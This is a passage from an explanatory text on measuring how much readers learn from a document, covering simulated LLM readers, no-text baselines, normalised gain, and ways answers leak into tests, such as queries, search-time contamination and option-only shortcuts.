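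When people could see the text while answering, they got 44.3% of questions right for the original passages and 48.2% for the simplified versions. Taking the text away lowered accuracy on these short passages by up to about 9 points for both versions, but left a gap of about 4 points between them.

Results may differ for long texts. In a pilot study, Guidroz and colleagues found that keeping a long text in view could turn a test of comprehension into a search for the answers, so they shortened the passages. Testing whether people can find answers in the text is reasonable for a contract or a manual, which people consult when they need something, but for a news article it makes more sense to test what they remember. Model readers with the text in view search it far more thoroughly than most people would, so using them is likely to produce scores that are too high for long reports whose main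 finding appears late in the text.

### Forecasting open questions in two steps

Because open questions come without a list of options, Band and colleagues split the model's reading into two steps. The model first extracts every proposed answer from the text. It then gives each one a probability based on the text, and all other answers get zero.

One test question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, the inventor of the car muffler, also invented for guns. The trained model wrote a paragraph giving the Maxim gun a 50% chance, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. The reader extracted the three answers and their probabilities from the text. Another prompt then checked whether the top answer meant the same as the answer key. It didn't, because the correct answer is the silencer. The log score was −2 bits, since the silencer had been given a 25% chance.

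Texts often express doubt in words instead of percentages. In a separate test on biographies, Band and colleagues gave the model a short list matching phrases to probabilities, such as "likely" to 75% and "possible" to 30%, based on a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases. For question answering with models that hadn't learned to express confidence, they took the first answer in the text and set its probability to 100%.

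This method penalizes an omission as heavily as a confident error. If a text never mentions the correct answer, the reader gives that answer zero probability, even if most people could have guessed it. Band and colleagues raised such zeros to 0.0001 during training, which still leaves a penalty of 13.3 bits. A more realistic reader would keep some probability for answers the text doesn't mention and divide it among them in the same proportions as before reading.

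Band and colleagues used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, as the simulated reader. To check its forecasts, they collected human judgments on 1,008 trivia questions, each with paragraphs from three models. For each paragraph, crowdworkers reported how confident it made them in their top answer and whether that answer was correct.

| Writer of the paragraph | Confidence: people and Claude (correlation) | Confidence: two people (correlation) | Correctness: people and Claude (kappa) |
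|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reader forecasts | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Taught to imitate hedged summaries | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Trained for factual accuracy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude and the crowdworkers agreed fairly well on which answers were correct, but less well on how confident a reader should be after reading the hedged paragraphs. The near-perfect figure in the last row means little, because those paragraphs rarely expressed doubt and Claude's confidence was fixed at 100%.

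The study probably overstates how closely Claude resembles an ordinary reader. The crowdworkers saw the correct answer and were told to interpret each paragraph literally. Band and colleagues used two qualifying tests to choose 15 of 117 people, then dropped five whose agreement with Claude fell below a kappa of 0.40. Excluding those five may have removed careless workers, but it also removed people who read differently from Claude.

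### The KnowledgeGain study with students

The first human study in KnowledgeGain tested people on what they had learned. Soós and colleagues collected three texts on each of 30 research topics: the paper's abstract, an article from the news site ScienceAlert, and a post or thread promoting the work on X. They recruited 30 science and engineering undergraduates and divided them into three groups of ten.

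The study used a crossover design. One group read news articles on the first ten topics, abstracts on the next ten and tweets on the last ten. The other two groups read the formats in different orders, so each topic appeared in all three formats and each student read all three. For each topic, the students answered six questions, read the text, and answered the same questions again without looking back at it. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

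| Format | Before | After | Gain | Reading time | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 21.7 | 80.3 | 58.6 | 168 seconds | 20.9 |
| Abstract | 21.2 | 75.2 | 54.0 | 92 seconds | 35.1 |
| Tweet or thread | 21.8 | 48.6 | 26.7 | 36 seconds | 44.4 |

News articles and abstracts both produced about twice the gain of tweets, and the difference between articles and abstracts was not statistically significant. This is a good result for the journalists, because the questions came from the abstracts. Readers of the abstracts missed a quarter of the questions, even though the abstracts contained every answer.

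The analysis averaged each student's scores over topics, so it doesn't account for variation between topics. The students were also more used to science than most readers of science news. A wider audience might have found the abstracts harder, which might have given the news articles a clear advantage.

### Charging for reading time

The ranking reverses in the last column of the table, where tweets produced the most gain per minute and news articles the least. But gain per minute is a poor target because it rewards extreme brevity. A sentence that takes five seconds to read and raises the score by 10 points produces a gain of 120 points per minute, nearly three times as much as a tweet, even though its reader learns very little.

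A better measure is a net score, which is the gain minus c points for each minute of reading. Moving from a tweet to an abstract adds 27.3 points and 56 seconds, so the abstract scores higher if c is below 29.1. Moving from an abstract to a news article adds 4.6 points and 76 seconds, so the article scores higher only if c is below 3.6. If c is above 44.4, even the tweet has a negative net score. The 3.6 threshold is very uncertain because the extra gain from the news article could be zero.

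Whether to penalize reading time depends on the purpose of the text. An extra page matters a lot to a doctor with two minutes between patients, but may not matter to someone reading for pleasure. If the tester doesn't know how much weight to give reading time, reporting it separately from the gain in prediction lets users of the results apply their own weight.

*Keep it Simple* (2021) describes a test in which readers could try again until they chose the correct answers. The researchers recorded how long readers took and how many attempts they needed. The study also reports reading speed adjusted for how much shorter the simplified text was. This adjustment helps show whether the wording is clearer, but it removes the credit for cutting unnecessary words, which also saves readers time.

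Model readers have no meaningful reading time, so the tester has to estimate it. According to research reviewed in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), length predicts a document's reading time particularly well. Word count is therefore a reasonable substitute, although it assumes that a dense paragraph takes no longer to read than an easy one of the same length.

### A simulated panel of students

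Soós and colleagues used the students' answers to build a simulated panel, called LLMSim, from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each simulated reader goes through the same stages as a student:

1. The model receives one of five personas based on how the students had answered. In a panel of 30, eight readers say "I do not know" unless the answer is obvious, eight remember only a vague takeaway, seven tend to garble a key detail, three guess quickly and four become overconfident after reading.
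2. Before reading, the model judges whether the question feels familiar. If it seems technical or unknown, the answer is "I do not know". Otherwise the model states a probability for each option, and the program draws one answer at random according to those probabilities.
3. The model reads the text and writes two versions of what the reader might remember, each with a probability. The program picks one.
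4. The model answers again from that memory alone, without the text, by the same random draw.

The memory step is needed because a model with access to the full text finds almost every answer. Drawing from stated probabilities makes the simulated readers differ from one another, as people do.

Soós and colleagues then tested what each component contributed. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above. They measured the KL divergence between the human and simulated shares of correct answers, wrong answers and "I do not know", where lower values mean a closer match. The last column shows the correlation between simulated and human gains.

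| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" | Overall divergence | Correlation with human gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 41% | 24% | | |
| Direct answers | 92% | 8% | 0% | 4.95 | −0.06 |
| Personas | 90% | 10% | 0% | 4.90 | −0.04 |
| Memory | 78% | 22% | 0% | 4.61 | 0.07 |
| "I do not know" option | 53% | 9% | 39% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Stated probabilities | 38% | 31% | 31% | 0.02 | 0.26 |

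The fall in divergence from 4.95 to 0.02 exaggerates the benefit of adding the "I do not know" option. The students often abstained, so a simulator that never does would have infinite divergence unless the calculation set a floor on probabilities. The reported figures match a floor of one in a billion. With a floor of one in a thousand, the first version's divergence would be about 1.6, and the benefit would appear much smaller.

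Matching the students' overall shares also doesn't show that the simulator can rank texts. A program that ignored the text and randomly gave correct answers 35% of the time, wrong answers 41% of the time and "I do not know" 24% of the time would have a divergence of zero, but it would give every text the same expected gain. If people gain 70 points from one article and 40 from another, a simulator that gives the first article 40 and the second 70 gets the average right but reverses the ranking.

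In the last step of the table, stated probabilities cut the overall divergence from 0.38 to 0.02, but the correlation with human gains stayed at about 0.27. Measured question by question, the final divergence was still 1.93. If both sets of gains are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.26 means the simulator puts two randomly chosen items in the same order as the students about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

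Even these results may be optimistic, because Soós and colleagues used the same students' answers to design the personas, tune the simulator and compare the versions. The simulator also uses a separate procedure for tweets, with its own thresholds for answering "I do not know", so a simulated comparison between a tweet and an article partly reflects this tuning. Soós and colleagues recommend using the simulator to screen large numbers of texts, not to replace people.

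The small effect of the personas fits research on simulated exam candidates. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that telling a model to answer at a given school grade changes its behaviour but doesn't reliably make it behave more like real students. According to work reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), ten models underestimated the difficulty of questions in a Brazilian national exam. Simulated candidates also tend to be too similar to one another, although their results preserve some of the ordering of questions from easy to hard. A reader who finds everything easy makes texts hard to compare, because a good text and a mediocre one will both score close to 100%.

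Mixing different models is another way to vary ability. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used models of several sizes and families as candidates for a database course. The resulting estimates of question difficulty had a correlation of 0.35 with estimates from real students.

### Can cheaper metrics predict what readers learn?

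Soós and colleagues tested whether word overlap or a model judge could predict human gains, which would make a simulated reader unnecessary. On 40 generated articles from a later human study, the correlation with normalised gain was 0.30 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and 0.23 for BERTScore, which compares meaning. For ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.29 for accuracy, 0.09 for clarity and −0.02 for completeness. When the judge was given the questions and rated how many the article would let a reader answer, the correlation was still only 0.17.

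Forty articles are too few to establish that the measure captures something the other metrics miss, as Soós and colleagues conclude, though they may be right. Every 95% interval includes zero, and ROUGE-2's runs from −0.06 to 0.62, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. ROUGE-2's correlation is also about as high as the simulated panel's 0.26 in the first study. The two figures come from different texts, so they don't show which method is better, but a simulated panel should beat simple metrics on the same articles before anyone pays to use it.

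### Asking a model to predict the readers

A tester could skip the simulation and ask a model how many readers would answer a question correctly after reading the text. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with small open models. A model wrote a note of at most 32 words about a passage without seeing the multiple-choice question about it. The same model then answered the question as a reader who had only the note. Finally, it saw the note and the question and forecast how many of 100 such readers would be right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

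The program took the forecast from the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. It used only the probabilities of the five permitted numbers, rescaled to add up to 1. But the quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models usually began by answering that question. In one check on a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the five numbers together had a typical probability of about one in a thousand trillion, but after rescaling they looked like an ordinary forecast.

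Guo and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the forecasts ranked the questions. AUC is the probability that a question the reader got right has a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.49 over three Qwen3 models and 240 passages. When the program started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the models continued with a number and the AUC rose to 0.62.

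The repaired forecasts were still poor. Their average Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%. Always forecasting each model's actual share of correct answers would have scored 0.215. Reading the number from the model's full written reply didn't solve the problem either, because the forecasts hardly varied. One model's forecast was 70 for 232 of the 240 passages.

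The study doesn't show how well models predict people, because the reader was the same model and gave a single fixed answer to each question. Larger models may also forecast better. But the study's warning applies to any model reader whose forecasts come from token probabilities. The tester should check how much total probability the permitted answers had before rescaling, and look at what the model writes when nothing restricts it. Rescaled probabilities can still rank answers well when that total is low. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the rescaled probabilities of "True" and "False" ranked trivia answers with an AUC of 0.86, despite tiny totals. The forecasts must be compared with actual results to find out whether they are useful.

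### Choosing and checking a reader

The test readers and reading conditions should match the intended audience. For the water main briefing, the council might recruit residents, give them two minutes to read it on a phone and have them answer from memory. Engineers planning the next stage of work could keep a longer report open while they answer. To test hundreds of drafts, the council can add a simulated reader, but it needs results from real residents to check the simulated reader's answers against.

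The check should use texts as similar to each other as the ones the tester will compare. A simulator that can tell a news article from a tweet may be useless for choosing between two decent articles. The tester should tune the simulator on some topics and evaluate it on others, comparing the gains for each text as well as the averages. If the audience includes strong and weak readers, the simulated readers should differ on the same questions as the real ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) warns that making a model less accurate doesn't ensure this. Existing exam data can help with a first check. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compares simulated pupils at four skill levels with real results from the US national mathematics assessment.

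Human gains are noisy too, which limits how strongly a simulator's gains can correlate with them. To estimate the limit, the tester can split the human panel in half at random and correlate the two halves' gains across texts. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full panel is 2h/(1 + h), and the highest expected correlation for a perfect simulator is the square root of that. With h = 0.5, the limit is 0.82, so a simulator that reaches 0.26 is doing badly. With h = 0.05, the limit is 0.31, so 0.26 is close to the best possible, and the tester needs more human readers before drawing any conclusion about the simulator.

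The number of texts also matters. If a simulator agrees with people on 18 of 30 pairs of texts (60%), the 95% margin of error is about 18 points, so the simulator may be no better than chance. With 60 of 100 independent pairs, the margin falls to about 10 points, which barely rules out chance. A simulator this weak can still help discard the worst of many drafts, but people should choose among the best.

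## Separating what the text taught from what the reader already knew

A well-informed reader can answer correctly regardless of what the text says. Exam designers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that college students scored well above chance on SAT reading questions without seeing the passages. Students with higher verbal SAT scores also did better, so part of the score measured general ability. Powers and Wilson (1993) note in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* that students can score above chance without the passages even on carefully constructed tests.

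Models can also answer many reading comprehension questions without the text. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained models to answer four-choice questions from three datasets without the passages. These models got 57%, 69% and 52% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Models that could read the passages got 85%, 84% and 70%.

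### Subtracting a no-text baseline

If the same readers answer the same questions about two texts, subtracting their no-text baseline can't change which text scores higher, because it takes the same number from both scores. Suppose readers get 85% right after briefing A, 80% after briefing B and 78% with no briefing. A leads by 5 points with or without the subtraction. But the gains over the baseline are only 7 and 2 points, so most of A's 85% reflects what readers already knew.

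A baseline without the text matters more when comparing scores on different questions. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) compares models on English exams at several levels. At level B1, a model that read the passages got 90% right, and one that never saw them got 50%. At the harder level C1, the figures were 57% and 51%. The B1 score is about 1.6 times the C1 score, but the gain from the passages is about seven times as large, at 40 points compared with 6. The C1 passages presumably contained the answers too, so the small gain there mostly reflects the model's difficulty in using them.

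Readers of two texts may also start with different levels of knowledge. In a second human study, Soós and colleagues compared science news from two generators. Accuracy after reading was 88.1% for their generator and 85.5% for the baseline, a significant difference. But accuracy before reading was 42.4% and 41.0%, so about half of the gap existed before anyone read the texts. The gains from reading differed by 1.1 points, which was not significant.

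If the tester randomly assigns different readers to each text, subtracting readers' earlier scores from their later ones can add more noise than it removes. Suppose scores have variance σ² both before and after reading, with correlation ρ between the two. The gain then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above one half. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 1.4σ². The tester can instead use regression to predict each reader's later score from the earlier one, and compare the residuals. Their variance is σ²(1 − ρ²), or 0.91σ² at the same correlation, and it never exceeds the variance of the gains or of the later scores alone. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial Achievement Spectrum* (2026) describes a similar shift in physics education, from single averages to models of the later score as a function of the earlier one.

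### Normalised gain

A class that starts at 71% can't gain more than 29 points. In 1998, Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, compared 62 physics courses whose average scores before teaching ranged from 18% to 71%. To put them on one scale, he divided each course's gain by the largest gain its starting score had left possible:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

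The raw gains had a correlation of −0.49 with the starting scores, so classes that started low tended to show larger gains. For normalised gains, the correlation was only 0.02. Courses built around discussion and hands-on activities had an average normalised gain of 0.48, compared with 0.23 for traditional lectures.

Normalising the gain can change which text scores higher. Suppose one text raises its readers' scores from 0.40 to 0.70, and a text on another subject raises its readers' scores from 0.80 to 0.92. The first text has the larger raw gain, 0.30 compared with 0.12. But the second has the larger normalised gain, 0.12/0.20 = 0.60 compared with 0.30/0.60 = 0.50, because it taught a larger share of the answers its readers were missing.

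Normalised gain also corrects for lucky guesses. Suppose readers know a share k of the answers before reading and k′ afterwards, and guess the rest with a chance c of being right. Their score before reading is k + (1 − k)c, and their raw gain is (k′ − k)(1 − c). Dividing this by the largest possible gain, (1 − k)(1 − c), gives a normalised gain of (k′ − k)/(1 − k), which doesn't depend on c. For example, a text that takes readers from knowing 20% of the answers to knowing 60% has a raw gain of 40 points on open questions and 20 on yes-or-no questions, but a normalised gain of 0.5 on both.

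The formula assumes a perfect score is possible. With the log score, where perfect is zero, the normalised gain is the share of the baseline penalty that the text removes. A text that moves a reader from 50% to a well-calibrated 80% on questions about the future removes 28% of the penalty on average. If 80% is the best forecast the evidence allows, a flawless text gets a normalised gain of only 0.28.

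PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, describes two ways to average normalised gains. The gain of averages, which is Hake's definition, applies the formula to the group's average scores. The average of gains applies it to each person's scores and then averages the results. The two can disagree even when the readers and questions are the same. Suppose two readers start at 0.2 and 0.8. Text A takes them to 0.6 and 0.8, and text B takes them to 0.3 and 0.9. Text A scores higher on the gain of averages (0.4 against 0.2), but text B scores higher on the average of gains (about 0.31 against 0.25).

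| | Raw gain | Gain of averages | Average of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Text B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

B wins in the last column because that method counts each point the stronger reader gains four times as heavily as a point the weaker reader gains.

Soós and colleagues used the average of gains as their main measure, which was 0.777 for their generator and 0.719 for the baseline (p = 0.048). For raw gain, the p-value was 0.695. Applying Hake's definition to their reported averages gives about 0.79 and 0.76, a smaller difference. The evidence that their generator teaches more is weak because the size of the effect depends so much on the formula.

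Normalised gain becomes unstable as the baseline approaches a perfect score. A reader who gets five of six questions right before reading and three afterwards has a normalised gain of −2, which cancels out four readers with gains of 0.5. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) points out that the gain is minus infinity if a reader starts with a perfect score and then slips, and undefined if the reader stays perfect. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) discusses normalised change, an alternative that divides a loss by the starting score instead. The reader who went from five to three would then score −0.4.

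Group averages are more reliable, but they still become less precise as the baseline rises. If the score after reading has a standard error of 0.03 and we treat the baseline as exact, the standard error of the normalised gain is 0.03/(1 − baseline). This is 0.05 at a baseline of 0.40, 0.15 at 0.80 and 0.60 at 0.95. The second text's lead of 0.10 in the earlier example would have a standard error of about 0.16, so the reversal could easily be noise.

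Critics have also argued that normalised gain is unfair to some groups. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d* (2016) cites a study in which men appeared to learn more than women only when the researchers used this measure. Researchers dispute whether the starting score itself causes such bias, because students who start high may also be better at scientific reasoning.

Testers should always publish the scores before and after reading, so that anyone can calculate the group's raw and normalised gain. Raw gain is the better main figure for a council choosing which briefing to send to its residents, because it measures how many more questions readers get right. Normalised gain is more useful for comparing texts on different subjects, and some studies of models' explanations of their own behaviour report it. If the baseline is above about 0.9, I wouldn't put much trust in a ranking by either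 measure, and harder questions would help more than a different formula.

### Model readers that bypass the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that model readers can often predict how a particular program will classify a text, even though this seems impossible to know in advance. The programs were classifiers, which sort texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation or film reviews by whether they are positive. The readers were four language models with at most 15 billion parameters, and the texts came from six datasets.

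Each round used 40 texts, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. In most versions of the test, the reader saw 20 of them with the classifier's outputs, and then predicted its outputs on the other 20. Some versions added one of three kinds of explanation to the first stage:

- concepts, which are lists of words describing patterns inside the classifier and the categories they support;
- attributions, which show how much each word in a text contributed to the output;
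- rationales, which are reasons that another language model wrote out in sentences.

Even when the reader got only a description of the task and the names of the categories, it matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets.

A score of 0.7 is high for a reader who has not seen any of the classifier's outputs. A reader who always gave the correct label would score only 0.5, matching the classifier on the half it got right and missing the other half. If r is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the reader matches and w is the share of its errors that the reader matches, the score is (r + w)/2. Even if r is 1, a score of 0.7 requires w to be 0.4, so the reader must have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors. Many of these errors were probably on texts that would mislead most models, such as the biography of a surgeon who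 also teaches.

Explanations made little difference. For three of the four readers, adding concepts to the prompt generally raised scores by one to three percentage points. Attributions significantly improved scores for only one reader, and rationales for none. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, was the weakest and did worse with most explanations than with the examples alone.

The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter either. For the category "dentist", one method listed words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence in favour, while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against, which are barely informative about dentists. Both methods scored 0.712 on the set of dentists, physicians and surgeons, averaged over the prompts with concepts.

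Readers most clearly relied on their own judgment when predicting a classifier's output on film reviews. Without examples, their predictions matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but across all versions they matched the classifier only 45 to 53% of the time. Telling readers to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

Poché and colleagues conclude that readers relied mainly on their own ability to do the task, but say this doesn't prove that readers ignored the explanations. The explanations may also have contained little new information. They helped most with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder.

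ConSim, an earlier version of the test, replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0" to try to remove the shortcut. A reader without examples or explanations can then only guess. But hiding the names means the reader must also work out what each label stands for.

To show the problem, Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that told the reader "Class_0" went with "surgeon", but nothing about how the classifier decides who is a surgeon. It beat every real method, scoring 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the category names were visible, the fake explanation added only 0.002. Masking the category names inside explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because synonyms could still reveal the categories.

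They recommend including such a baseline, reporting several readers separately, choosing tasks that models can't easily solve, and using more of the classifier's errors. But if a test with two categories contained only errors, a reader could get full marks by always choosing the opposite of the truth. Reporting r and w separately would avoid this. Larger readers, or ones that reason before answering, might make better use of explanations than the small models in this study.

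### Other controls for prior knowledge

A baseline measures prior knowledge without removing it. Testers have several ways to reduce it, each with a cost.

| Control | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Telling readers to ignore what they know | Readers comply only partly, and the tester can't see how far |
| Removing questions that readers can already answer | The test loses basic facts and can't detect harm to readers who were right |
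| Using events after the reader's training data | Suitable questions are scarce |
| Inventing the facts | The test can't show whether a writer gets real facts right |
| Using weaker readers | They may read badly as well as know less |
| Asking where the common belief is wrong | Surprising facts get too much weight |

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), telling models to ignore what they knew only partly worked. Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. All the models' training data ended after the first 201 events and before the other 276, so the models would have done equally well on both sets if the instruction had fully worked. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the sets. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so difficulty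 doesn't explain the remaining gap.

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Their reasoning rarely mentioned anything after the cut-off, so reading it would not have exposed the leak. The remaining gap was 0.086 for models trained to reason and 0.064 for the others. The instruction worked worst on politics, closing 33% of the gap, compared with 91% for business. Knowledge of an election is probably harder for models to set aside than knowledge of a company's quarterly figures.

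Band and colleagues used such an instruction because they wanted to study people who rely heavily on the model's knowledge. Their two-step procedure also somewhat limits the influence of prior knowledge, since the reader can give probability only to answers it found in the text. But prior knowledge can still affect how the reader divides probability among those answers. One check is to give the reader a text that lists the possible answers without favouring any. A reader that follows the instruction should give each answer the same probability.

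Text can also suppress knowledge that the tester expects the reader to use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews work in which models that knew an answer disregarded it in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came before the question. A reader who gets 80% right with no text might get about 32% right after an unrelated one. If a real briefing brings this reader to 70%, that score is 10 points lower than with no text but 38 points higher than with the unrelated text. Testers who use model readers should measure both baselines.

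**Removing known questions.** Liusie and colleagues offer a way to find questions that readers can answer without the passage. They convert the entropy H of a model's forecast, made without the passage, into an effective number of options, 2^H. For a four-option question, this is 4 when the forecast rates all options equally likely and 1 when it is certain. Three graduate students who also answered without the passages got 92% right on the 100 questions where the model was most certain and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain, so people can use much the same shortcuts as the model. A different audience, however, might not know the same things.

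Filtering can also create a false gain. Suppose a reader guesses on 100 four-choice questions and gets 25 right, and the tester removes those 25. The baseline on the remaining 75 appears to be zero, but the reader would get about 19 right by guessing again. The tester should therefore measure a new baseline after filtering.

**Later events.** On events after their training data, Li and colleagues' models had an average Brier score of about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so there was almost no prior knowledge to subtract. But a model's stated cut-off date is unreliable, because companies publish it to warn users about stale answers, and the true date can be a few months later. Paleka and colleagues recommend counting from the model's release and watching for later updates to its system prompt. A comparison of several readers can use only events after the latest cut-off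 among them. Using an older model as the reader leaves more questions to choose from, provided it reads well enough.

Using invented facts stops readers from remembering the answers, but they can still guess. Before reading the invented water main briefing, the reader was already 90% sure of cast iron. Invented facts also have to be believable. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, while clumsy substitutions can signal to a model that something is wrong. A model's own knowledge may also bias it when it marks answers, as *Task Matters* (2025) warns.

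**Weaker readers.** Soós and colleagues told their simulated readers to act like students, but this did little to weaken them. A smaller model knows less, but Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest that it may also be worse at using what it reads. People who read well but are new to the subject are a better choice if the tester can afford them.

**Common misconceptions.** The physics tests in Hake's survey offered wrong answers drawn from interviews with students. Guessing among the five options would get 20%, but students who held the usual mistaken beliefs could score lower, so a correct answer after reading is strong evidence that the text changed the reader's mind. The question about the leaks works the same way if most residents wrongly believe that the stretch by the station leaked most. Using only such questions would teach readers to pick the surprising option, so testers should mix them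 with ordinary ones. The correction for guessing also fails on these questions, because readers with a false belief aren't guessing at random.

### When the text spoils a right answer

A gain is the share of questions readers newly get right minus the share they newly get wrong. Suppose readers start with 60 of 100 questions right. Text A corrects 20 of their 40 wrong answers but spoils 15 of their 60 right ones. Text B corrects five and spoils none. Both texts have a gain of five points, but they would affect readers with different starting scores very differently. The table assumes that each text corrects and spoils answers at the same rates for everyone.

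| Right before reading | Gain from text A | Gain from text B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +35 points | +10 points |
| 60% | +5 points | +5 points |
| 90% | −17.5 points | +1.25 points |

Text A lowers the score of anyone who starts with more than two thirds of the answers right. A tester would hide this by reporting only the average gain of five points, or by removing the questions that readers could already answer.

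Normalised gain can also hide such harm. Soós and colleagues could compute it for only 578 of their 640 pairs of reader and article, because in the others the reader had a perfect score before reading. Those scores could only stay the same or fall, so leaving them out hides any that fell.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) separately analyses the questions that a model answers correctly without any text, to show how often wrong or mixed passages lead the model to answer them wrongly. A reader-prediction test can likewise report how often each writer's briefing turns readers' correct answers into wrong ones. Some answers will change by chance, so the tester should have readers answer twice with no text in between. With model readers, the tester can also try an unrelated passage of the same length. If it turns as many correct answers into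 wrong ones as the briefing does, the problem is probably the reader.

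## Answers that leak into the test

Leakage occurs when the answer key affects the score by any route other than the content the test is meant to measure. Whether a stated answer counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the text. If a council asks for a briefing on its water main, readers need to know that most of the lost water escaped under the market square, and the test should reward the briefing for saying so. But if a model turns down a loan application and has to explain why, "We rejected your application" should earn nothing, because it gives no reason. A passage meant to teach long division also fails if it only prints the answers to the exercises.

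Even in a report, it matters how the writer found the answer. A writer who gives the right reopening date after reading the contractor's schedule has done the job well. If the writer found the tester's answer key online, or a news story published after the reopening, the score won't predict how well they would cover the next project.

### When the query gives away the question

Band and colleagues used trivia questions reworded as requests that start with "Write a paragraph about". If the trivia question is "What did the inventor of the car muffler also invent for guns?", the request will probably mention his inventions, and the writer can spend the whole paragraph on them.

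A test built this way still measures whether the writer knows the answer and expresses a justified level of confidence in it, which is what Band and colleagues wanted to know. But it doesn't measure whether the writer can work out which facts a reader will need, which is much of the work of writing a report. A writer who would leave the silencer out of a general article about the inventor can score as well as one who would include it.

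Band and colleagues also tested their model on biographies of 500 people, where the request named only the person. The model's stated confidence still matched its accuracy fairly well, so it had learned more than how to answer a thinly disguised question. However, they checked the claims in each biography instead of asking readers questions, so this test doesn't measure how well the model chose which facts to include either.

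When a query leaks its test question, readers' predictions improve much more on that question than on others about the same subject. To check for this, the tester can have a model guess the test questions from the queries and write only a list of likely answers. If these lists score nearly as well as the real reports, the queries reveal too much. The tester can fix this by naming only the subject in each query and testing readers on several questions about it.

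### When the writer has already seen the questions

Public question sets end up in training data, and a model that searches the web while it writes can also find them during the test. A larger gain on published questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty is a sign of leakage.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such finds by research agents, which are models that search in many steps before answering. They distinguished three levels of contamination:

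- the search results include a site that hosts test sets or exam questions;
- the agent opens a page with the question's wording or the article behind it, but not the answer;
- the agent opens a page with both the question and the answer.

Their main experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent opened a page containing the answer. On 324 of these, it got 98% right, compared with 84% on questions where the search had only turned up a suspicious site. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaked answers to those 324 raised its overall accuracy by about two points.

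Wang and colleagues report the largest inflation, 4%, on 149 questions from a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, and its accuracy on the questions where no suspicious site came up, 20.8%. But their detector found a page containing the answer for only three of the 149 questions, and those three could account for at most two of the four points. The rest may be due to chance or to differences in difficulty.

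For a report writer, the middle level usually isn't leakage, because finding the article that the tester drew the questions from is good research, as long as the writer doesn't find the questions themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend blocking agents from pages that contain the test, publishing search logs and keeping questions private. After freezing the texts, a tester can also write a second set of questions that no writer can have seen.

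### When the wording or the options give away the key

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Question set | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU, from human exams | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, with extra wrong options by GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% |

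Wrong options written by a model seem especially easy to spot. Accuracy rose to 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a model had written every question and option. Shortcuts are also hard to remove. The trained model got 87% on HellaSwag but 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce shortcuts.

Before this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options, so a prompted reader may miss clues that a trained one uses. Testers who train a small model to stand in for a reader should run this check on the trained model too.

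Length is a common clue to the correct answer. *SUREON* (2026), a test about videos of surgery, originally had wrong options that were shorter than the correct answers. The researchers rewrote them to similar lengths, then ran a blind test that gave models the question and options but no video. Accuracy close to chance would mean that the wording revealed little about which option was correct.

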